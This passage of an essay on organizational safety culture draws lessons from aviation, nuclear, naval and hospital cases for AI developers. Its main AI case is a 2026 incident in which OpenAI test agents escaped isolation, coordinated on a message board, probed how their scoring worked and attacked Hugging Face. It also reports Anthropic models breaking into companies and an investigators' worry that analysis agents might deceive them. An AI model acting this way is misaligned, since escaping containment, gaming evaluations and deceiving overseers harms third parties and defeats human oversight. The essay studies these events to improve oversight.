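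The outside investigators of the OpenAI incident had no such powers. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organization. OpenAI invited them for two days and later extended the visit to six. They took no payment. Their report answers seven questions that they had agreed on with OpenAI. The company could remove nonpublic information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important beyond what they mention.

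They had about 1,300 records of agents' work to study, many millions of words long. They could not read most of this themselves, so they used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and warn that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

Even so, the outsiders improved on OpenAI's account. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. That calls for a different fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that goal.

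The agreed questions did not cover the safeguards, OpenAI's response to the incident, or the agents' earlier behavior in training. The investigators therefore studied the agents in detail, but the only detailed public account of the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. As a result, outsiders had less chance to test the organizational explanation than any other. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists unanswered questions, including why OpenAI did not stop the evaluation when it discovered the message board.

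One reader responded to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by calling for access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

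A board for AI accidents would have to work faster than the NTSB, which took 20 months in Tempe, because a company may replace its models several times in that period. The outside report on OpenAI appeared five weeks after the company disclosed the incident. Its narrow scope helped make that speed possible, but interviewing the people on call on June 27 would not have taken long.

### What people could have known at the time

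Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable", and wrote that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen. Toner's title makes a similar claim about Hugging Face. Such judgments are easy to make after an accident, when everyone knows which warnings mattered. It is fairer to ask what people knew when they made each decision, and what they would have had to give up to be more cautious.

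Uber's earlier accidents gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit Uber's car. But Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew its cars would encounter them, and it still put software on the road that did not account for them. It also knew that some operators used their phones, and it already had the cameras to check. Reviewing a sample of the videos would have taken little effort, so criticizing Uber for not doing it does not require hindsight.

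The advice on June 27 is harder to judge. The agents' task was to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity may have looked like part of the test. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, letting the run continue was a routine decision that happened to go wrong. But the responders had found agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, and stopping an internal test for a few days would probably have caused OpenAI little trouble.

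The restart on July 7 is easier to criticize. By then, OpenAI knew that someone had taken over an internal service, and ten days earlier its responders had linked suspicious activity on that service to ExploitGym agents. Nobody could have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face next. But they had broken in through a flaw that even the manufacturer did not know about, so the staff had little reason to think that fixing that one flaw would contain them.

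## What safety culture is

When the NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for Uber's weak oversight, the phrase was more than thirty years old and still had no agreed meaning. In *Taming Prometheus*, a review of how people talk about safety and culture, Silbey (2009) found an early use from 1984. After the disaster at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers said that other countries did not share America's "safety culture". Eight months later, Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

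"Safety culture" became a technical term because of Chernobyl. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a 1986 report on the accident and made it a basic principle of management in 1988. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The group meant this to cover structures, such as who reports to whom, as well as attitudes. It expected managers to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions to help them examine their own practices.

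The phrase "warranted by their significance" is the difficult part of the definition to apply. Silbey quotes the anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and thought that judging significance in a particular case was the whole problem. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 may well have given the alert all the attention they thought it deserved.

A 2002 definition, which Silbey quotes from a summary of dozens of uses, describes safety culture as the lasting priority that "everyone in every group at every level" gives to the safety of workers and the public. It also includes people learning from mistakes and the organization rewarding them accordingly. Neither learning nor rewards appear in the 1991 definition, which covers only nuclear plants. The 2002 definition barely covers structures, such as whether anyone has the authority to stop the work.

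Both definitions describe only a good culture, so an organization that neglects danger would have no safety culture rather than a bad one. A more useful, neutral definition is the shared assumptions, norms and practices that shape how an organization treats danger. Strong norms can be dangerous. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes how the crews of late nineteenth-century British warships competed to have the shiniest surfaces, because this won their captains promotion. Sailors took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

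### Climate, policy and compliance

Safety climate is what employees say at a given time about the priority of safety. Researchers usually trace its study to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who published on it in 1980, before safety culture was a technical term. Frank Guldenmund's 2000 review of the research treated climate as the visible expression of a deeper culture. If 80 percent of the engineers at an AI company say in March that their managers would delay a launch for safety, their answers describe the climate. If a test then fails two days before a launch in November, the managers' response will depend on the culture, and the engineers' prediction may prove wrong. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) mentions an offshore platform where staff gave fairly good answers to a questionnaire not long before a near catastrophe.

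The IAEA's advisers wanted every operator to have a written policy stating that safety overrides production schedules if necessary. Such a policy differs from safety culture because a company can publish it without anyone expecting to act on it.

Compliance means following the rules. The advisers considered good practices essential but not sufficient "if applied mechanically". For example, a nurse in the invented emergency department might check every waiting patient every twenty minutes, as the rule requires. If she sees a patient turn pale five minutes after one check and waits fifteen minutes for the next, she has still complied fully. Kroll and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, in which an organization produces the required documents without reducing the risk. They think a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none, because it can hide the decisions that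 matter.

### One AI company at three levels

Edgar Schein, who studied organizations at MIT, thought that understanding a culture requires looking beneath what its members do and say. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) distinguishes visible practices, stated values and the assumptions that members take for granted. His example is the American company that praises teamwork but pays bonuses to individuals. When he asked why, the answer was that only an individual can really be held accountable.

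Now take an AI company that publishes a safety policy but rewards only launches.

| Level | What an observer would find |
|---|---|
| Visible practices | Everyone promoted last year had launched a product, and safety tests get whatever time is left |
| Stated values | "We will not release a model until it is safe" |
| Underlying assumption | Perhaps "we can always fix it after the launch" |

An outsider could discover in a day that the first two levels conflict. The third level takes longer to uncover, and it determines which repair will work. If people assume that they can fix anything later, managers could show them cases where nobody could, such as when strangers have already downloaded a model. If people instead assume that nobody can measure an accident that did not happen, the company needs a way to recognize preventive work. New bonuses alone might fail in both cases.

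Schein doubted that questionnaires could reach this level and preferred to interview groups. A colleague of his asked workers what the important rules were, whether it was ever all right to break one, and if so, why. Workers at a New York utility said they took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses steamed up. Engineers at the AI company might say that they skip the last safety test when a change is small. The useful part would be how they decide that a change is small.

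The interviews might also reveal several cultures. Schein thought that executives, designers and operators each have their own assumptions about safety, and he doubted that one set of assumptions could describe a whole organization. One executive told Schein that he wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program", apparently without noticing that cost was his real concern.

### Reason's five parts

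James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, believed that culture matters most in organizations with many safeguards. He thought only culture could weaken all of them, because only culture is as widespread in the organization as they are. His claim is too strong, since a shared database or a budget cut can also weaken many safeguards. But culture helps explain why people leave known weaknesses alone. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore. The group treasurer later said "there was always something else more pressing".

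Reason divided a safe culture into five parts. Aviation writers still use this list, for example in *The case for change*, an article about aviation workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | Meaning | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The people in charge know what could make the system fail | The release committee knows which tools the product team has added |
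| Reporting | Staff report errors and near misses, including their own | An engineer reports that she gave an agent too many permissions |
| Just | Everyone knows which conduct leads to punishment and accepts the line as fair | She has nothing to fear, but a colleague who switched off the logs to save effort does |
| Flexible | In an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most | The person on call stops a run without asking a director |
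| Learning | The organization draws the right conclusions and acts on them | The company changes how every team grants permissions |

The parts of a safety culture depend on one another. Reason writes that commercial aviation has about one fatal accident per million departures, which is too few to guide safety decisions. To stay informed, an airline therefore needs reports of near misses. Staff will write these reports only if they trust the airline to treat them justly.

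Reason explains justice with three technicians who each miss the same dangerous crack in an aircraft. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second can't be bothered and walks underneath with a flashlight. The third does the same, but only because the stand is broken, there are no lights and the aircraft is about to leave. The second and third break the same rule and make the same mistake, but Reason would discipline only the second, because the airline put the third in an impossible position. He also rejects a "no blame" culture, since colleagues know who the reckless people are and lose respect for managers who ignore them.

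### Three ways to treat bad news

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. These rows come from Geraghty's *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, which reproduces his scheme.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| People who bring bad news | The organization "shoots" them | It neglects them | It trains them |
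| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Seek justice | Inquire into the causes |

Bad news can disappear without anyone being punished, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The result fits the pathological type, but the way it came about fits the bureaucratic one, so the types are best used to describe particular episodes. At OpenAI, the news of the agents' message board reached the staff on call but not the leaders who approved the restart. That resembles the bureaucratic type, though one episode isn't enough to classify a whole company.

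### Can managers design a culture?

Reason thought managers could change a safety culture, at least in part. He distinguished what an organization *is*, meaning its members' beliefs and values, from what it *has*, such as its practices and controls. Adults seldom change their beliefs because someone tells them to, but managers can change the practices, and people may change their beliefs once they start acting differently. The IAEA takes a similar view in practice, offering a tool for setting goals, making changes and measuring progress that World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes as comprehensive.

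Silbey objects that this treats culture as a machine part. She finds three ideas of culture in the research: a set of attitudes that causes safe behavior, an organization engineered to be reliable, and something that emerges from everything people do together and that nobody fully controls. She defends the third, and Kroll and colleagues agree, borrowing her point that engineers can't install culture the way they install an operating system. In their view, culture grows out of history, incentives and power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot will succeed only if the airline has already decided to accept the consequences.

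Silbey says the promoters of safety culture hardly mention power. Her best evidence is a 2005 accident at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named workers' fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel replied that the workers were tired because managers relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also wrongly concluded from its improving rate of personal injuries that the design and upkeep of its plants were safe. A company that defines safety culture as the attitudes of its staff will tend to look for faults among the people with the least power to fix them.

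Dekker and Nyce (2014) argue that training that encourages junior crew members to speak up treats power as a possession that senior people can share. They suggest studying it instead as a process that runs through everything an organization does. A junior engineer may have a formal right to object to a launch and still know that the people she would be objecting to will decide her next project.

Silbey also notes that mentions of safety culture in the press and journals rose from 570 in the 1990s to more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007, while unions, regulators and courts in the United States were losing their power to make companies pay for injuries. She suggests that talk of culture suited a period when individuals were expected to take responsibility for risk. This timing is weaker evidence, because many things changed in those years, and she doesn't claim that one trend caused the other.

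The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Reason proposed changing the rules about reporting and punishment, which are part of how an organization uses power. Kroll and colleagues also recommend practices, and want incentives that protect people who raise concerns. So managers can change the conditions that shape a culture, though they can't be sure what culture will result. Silbey's criticism does rule out programs in which a company campaigns to change attitudes but leaves bonuses, staffing and the authority to stop work unchanged.

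### When the explanation repeats the accident

"Poor safety culture" can also be an empty explanation. Suppose an investigator says that nobody fixed a valve because the plant had a poor safety culture. If the only evidence of that culture is the unrepaired valve, the investigator has not explained why nobody fixed it.

Hopkins, the sociologist who defended the Swiss cheese model, thinks culture is more a description than an explanation. According to Le Coze, Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture" and ask instead how an organization's culture as a whole affects safety. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) warn that researchers lose rigor when they narrow culture to safety alone. Silbey adds that writers who name culture as a cause often leave out the mechanism, and that people notice a safety culture only once it has failed.

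An investigator can avoid circular reasoning by using evidence that existed before the accident and would have been worrying even if the accident had not happened. The NTSB did this to some extent. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan, which anyone could have established the year before Herzberg died. The investigator should also say how the culture led to the harm. "The head of operations was also the safety manager, so nobody independent assessed the risk of removing the second operator" is an explanation that someone could check and find false. The word "culture" adds little to it, and Hopkins is right that the particulars provide much of the explanation. The word is still useful when the same assumption shows up in many separate decisions, because then correcting one decision will not be enough.

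A diagnosis of poor safety culture is most convincing when it is made before an accident. In 2007 the panel on Texas City reported that the safety culture of BP's American refineries was damaged. In 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP, and the National Academies note that independent investigators again found the safety culture deficient. The second disaster only partly supports the panel's diagnosis, because the panel had studied refineries and the explosion happened on a drilling rig. The support would be stronger if someone had also diagnosed other oil companies in 2007 and we could compare their safety records since.

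### An accident in which nobody broke a rule

The Chernobyl accident made the term "safety culture" famous, but the concept is hard to apply to it. In Reason's account, the operators were overconfident and switched off one safety system after another to finish a test. Kroll and colleagues report that the operators told investigators they had faithfully followed procedure. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy article, cites a later finding that partly supports them. The operators did put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but on several vital matters they violated no policy because none existed. Nor had anyone told the plant's management how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power.

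If safety culture meant compliance, the later finding would largely clear the plant. Under Reason's broader idea, the culture that failed was mainly that of the Soviet nuclear industry. It had kept its accidents secret for 35 years, even from people who ran reactors, so the operators could not have been informed.

This rescue could become too easy, because an investigator can always find a larger group whose culture was at fault. Reason limits it by focusing on what an organization does about the weaknesses it knows of, since even an excellent culture will miss some. Suppose that the nurses in the emergency department do every recheck on time and a patient dies because the electronic record was wrong. The hospital has a cultural problem if staff had been complaining about wrong records for months, but the death is not evidence of a poor culture if this was the first wrong record anyone had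 seen and nobody had grounds to suspect the system.

### A company that is afraid and keeps racing

The opposite case is an AI company whose staff care a great deal about catastrophic risk, but which still releases new models as fast as its competitors do. The staff joined because of that concern, discuss the risk openly, and would give excellent answers to a survey.

Reason wrote that people in a safe culture "do not forget to be afraid". The people at this company are already afraid, so fear can't be enough to make a culture safe. Schein's third level, the assumptions people take for granted, suggests why. If everyone at the company assumes that a less careful rival will win if they slow down, worrying more about catastrophe gives them more reason to hurry. A campaign to make them care more about safety could therefore speed them up.

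The assumption might also be true. In that case, part of the cause lies in how the companies interact, and no single company can remove it by changing its own culture. Kroll and colleagues argue that even well-designed practices fail when the economy rewards speed, which is one reason they want outside pressure on companies. The company still has a poor safety culture by the 1991 definition, because safety is not its overriding priority, but its managers can't work out what to do from that definition.

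Precautions that would barely slow the company down are more informative about its safety culture. Its staff could read the alerts from their own tests, pass bad news to the people who approve restarts, and let a junior engineer pause an internal experiment for a day. A company that does all this and still releases quickly may be a careful organization under competitive pressure, and one would expect it to support rules that slow both it and its rivals. Competition is a poor excuse for neglecting even these precautions.

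## How safety culture is built

An AI company could read its own alerts and let junior engineers pause a test without falling far behind its rivals, but someone has to make these precautions habits. People disagree about whether managers can design a culture, but managers can introduce practices, and researchers have studied how some of these work. Reason (1997) advised against relying on a disaster to create a safety culture, because conversions to the "safety faith" after an accident are too often short-lived. He thought a safety culture grows slowly out of practical measures that people keep up.

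### What leaders do when safety costs money

Staff learn what their managers want by watching what happens when two goals conflict. If a director delays a profitable launch because one test is unfinished, and everyone knows why, engineers will take unfinished tests more seriously next time. The effect wears off if the director never does it again, or if lower-level managers keep promoting whoever ships fastest.

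Some of the better evidence comes from much lower in the hierarchy. *Improving construction site safety through leader-based verbal safety communication* (Kines, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) followed five gangs of Danish construction workers. The foremen spoke with their workers several times a day, but the workers said safety came up in only 6 to 16 percent of these exchanges. The researchers coached two of the foremen and gave them feedback every two weeks. In those two gangs together, exchanges about safety became 4.6 times as common. The level of safety that observers recorded, in such things as railings and walkways, rose by 7 percent in one gang and 12 percent in the other. The other three gangs showed no significant change.

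The study suggests that workers respond to what their immediate boss keeps bringing up, though five work gangs are a small sample. Mentioning a railing also requires no sacrifice from a foreman. For chief executives who give up revenue for safety, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases.

### Separate authority: the Navy's SUBSAFE program

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the admiral in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety described the background to Congress. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test as many as they could without delaying the ship. Of the 145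 joints they tested, 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard when it went to sea.

The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which divides authority among three groups. Program managers control the money and the schedule. A separate group of engineers sets the technical requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits the work. A program manager who wants a cheaper valve can choose only from valves the engineers have accepted.

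SUBSAFE also requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which means facts from measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. If the record for a welded joint is missing, the Navy cannot certify the joint, even if the welder has a good reputation and everyone believes the joint is sound. Whoever wants to take the submarine to sea must therefore prove that it is safe, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

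Before 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. At that rate it would have lost at least twenty more by now, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Luck can't explain a difference that large, but better designs and training might explain part of it. The record is also weak evidence about the safety office in particular, because the Navy didn't make that office independent until 1985, after more than twenty years without losing a certified submarine.

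Required evidence can also be false, so it works only if somebody occasionally repeats a test. According to the US Justice Department, a metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel castings for submarine hulls falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. The Navy's auditors had records for all of those batches.

Other organizations have found SUBSAFE worth copying. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) records that a NASA team studied it closely in the second half of 2002 and finished an interim report six weeks before the loss of Columbia, too late to help the crew. The board that investigated the accident then recommended that NASA set up its own independent technical authority.

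AI developers could copy SUBSAFE's division of authority fairly directly. Barkett and colleagues recommend a safety organization that can delay a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. SUBSAFE's standard of evidence would be harder to copy. The program covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface if water comes in, and engineers know how to test for both. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is hiding its aims. AI developers also have competitors who may release first if safety work causes a delay, a pressure the Navy doesn't face.

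### Authority to stop work

Some hospitals have given staff a right to stop work like the one sailors have on a carrier's flight deck. In a Michigan program, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a catheter into a large vein, unless it was an emergency. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports data from 103 intensive care units, where the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

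The program also included training, checklists and regular feedback, and it had no control group. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days during a similar program in England, but units that had not yet joined were improving too. The right to stop a doctor may have helped in both places, but neither study can show how much.

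People are unlikely to use their right to halt a run if they expect to suffer for it, and using it well also depends on judgment. OpenAI's responders in June advised that the run could continue, so a stronger right to halt it would have made no difference unless they had read the alert differently. A company can help by agreeing in advance on which events stop a test automatically, so that stopping it doesn't depend on someone's courage.

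### Reporting without blame

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The program is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA still funds it. The table summarizes its rules.

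| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What do people report? | Unsafe conditions, near misses and mistakes, including their own |
| Who reports? | Mainly pilots, but also controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew |
| Who receives the report? | NASA analysts, who can call the reporter for details before they remove the name |
| What protection does the reporter get? | The FAA does not use the report to punish anyone, and waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days |
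| What falls outside the protection? | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, and people with another violation in the past five years |

The penalty waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is more dependable than appealing to public spirit. The waiver is limited, since the FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. It has no authority to order fixes, so it sends alerts to the people who can require them.

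Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, and nobody has isolated the system's effect on accidents, since flying became safer for many reasons after 1976. The evidence that protecting people who report leads to more reports is clearer. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes would not face punishment, while those who failed to report could. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* says that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, an increase too large to be explained by more dangerous flying alone.

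A shared system might suit AI developers for the same reason that it suited United and TWA. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. An early warning from one of them could have helped the other. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) ranked incident reporting and the sharing of security information highest among the measures considered. Between 70 and 91 percent called it effective, depending on the type of risk, but this was informed opinion about a system that nobody had tried at scale. Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of people could have written a report about an unusual experiment.

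### Answers to dissent

In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues examined, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers followed the proper processes when they overruled them. The paper therefore recommends that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. Managers then have to give a reason and sign it, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was sound. The practice fails when the answers become boilerplate, such as "we have considered this and judge the risk acceptable", which could be used to answer any objection.

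Some organizations try to produce dissent by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups that included an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the assigned role that were tested. This was a laboratory exercise that scored ideas, which is quite different from a launch decision with money at stake. But the result fits common experience, because people know that an appointed critic will stop objecting when the meeting ends.

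Organizations that already have sincere dissenters should first try to keep them. Kroll and colleagues want companies to accept and reward "curmudgeons", whom they define as pathologically critical thinkers. Barkett and colleagues suggest a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines, before a release, that the release has gone badly and works out which decisions led to the failure. Everyone is asked for doubts at once, so a person with a real one does not have to raise it alone.

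### Learning from near misses

A near miss lets people learn about a danger without suffering the loss, but they often draw the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because of luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed.

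An organization can correct for this by basing how thoroughly it investigates on what could plausibly have happened. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, finds nothing useful and stops. If the organization classes this as harmless, it may fix the flaw that let the agent out and move on. If it asks what a more persistent agent would have done, it will also want to know why the agent was trying to get out.

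Repeated incidents can indicate whether an organization has learned from earlier ones. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The second escape suggests that the earlier fixes were incomplete, although the pause and disclosure suggest that the company had become quicker to stop training.

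### What the law asks of AI developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a measure on "healthy risk culture", which is unusual in a legal document. The measure applies to companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, and it lists seven examples of such a culture. A California law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers since January 2026. The table compares the six mechanisms with the Code and SB 53.

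| Mechanism | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' choices | Leaders explain the safety framework to staff and provide people, money and computing power | No rule on spending |
| Independent safety function | The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products | None |
| Authority to stop work | No right for individual employees | No right for individual employees |
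| Reporting without blame | Staff use internal channels, and the company does not retaliate | Anonymous channel at large developers, ban on retaliation |
| Answers to dissent | Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Near misses | Reports on serious incidents include related patterns, such as near misses | Only incidents that meet the law's definition |

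Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, which would not have met the Code's rule on independence. But the Code is optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which European officials have been able to enforce since August 2026. The signs of a healthy culture are also only examples, so a company could lack several of them and still argue that it had done enough.

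According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous reports, and their responses, with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. If an employee shows in court that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

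LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the protections. Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. All employees can report violations of the law, but only those responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

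This threshold would have excluded the most useful report in the OpenAI case. A responder who disagreed with letting the run continue on June 27 could have reported that agents were using a message board they were not supposed to have, but few people could have shown reasonable cause to expect fifty deaths from it. The law suits an employee who has discovered something terrible, but most of the warnings in this subject's history looked minor at the time.

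Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that officials must be able to check claims, such as a claim that a model evades control. It also reports that California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert.

Companies had some channels for reporting concerns before the law required them. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a dispute over agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticizing it. Anthropic, in its safety policy of the same year, promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of that policy. Outsiders can easily verify that a channel has been published, but it is much harder for them to tell whether people trust it.

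### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic provided an unusually clear example of a leader's visible choice. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

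The delay seems to postpone danger by much less than its own length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up, it might delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

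Both assessments can be right, because staff can learn a lot about a company's priorities from a decision that barely changes its schedule. But outsiders cannot see what the company would otherwise have done. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. SB 53 makes this more plausible, since it forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks and protects any employee who reports one.

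OpenAI has also stopped training, though in response to incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced a pause. Delaying without an accident is better evidence of a company's priorities, if the account of the delay is true, because stopping is easier when everyone can see the reason.

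### What the employees say

Other evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in February and warned of risks. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". Coxon told NPR that models were improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) adds that many, though not all, researchers share some version of this concern.

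Then, in November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

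Neither company responded to NPR. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed a training run for security reasons.

Testimony like this is good evidence that some employees at these companies are worried and that some of them do not trust their managers to act on their concerns. It cannot show how common this distrust is, because two dozen sources are a small part of a workforce of thousands, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. But critics also resign, so the employees who remain may seem more satisfied than the company's conduct deserves.

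The subject of the testimony also matters. Coxon's main claim is that nobody can yet control very capable models, and being an employee does not settle whether that is true. Others can check an employee's report that managers ignored a particular test result on a particular day. Most of the public statements from 2026 are like Coxon's claim. They describe a danger and a mood, and give few details about who overruled whom.

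Admissions by the companies carry more weight, because companies have little reason to invent them. Gioino reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that its models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies. Evaluators can have a good reason to switch off a safeguard in a test, since they want to know what a model can do without it, but they have less reason to switch off the monitoring that would alert them when the test has gone wrong.

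### Can one careful company last?

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by going faster, whatever the others do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the same problem in research, where the first to adopt strict standards of evidence are at a disadvantage.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract people. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable for any practice that appeals to recruits or customers and requires little sacrifice. An anonymous reporting channel would spread this way, but a six-month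 delay probably would not. Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is real and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

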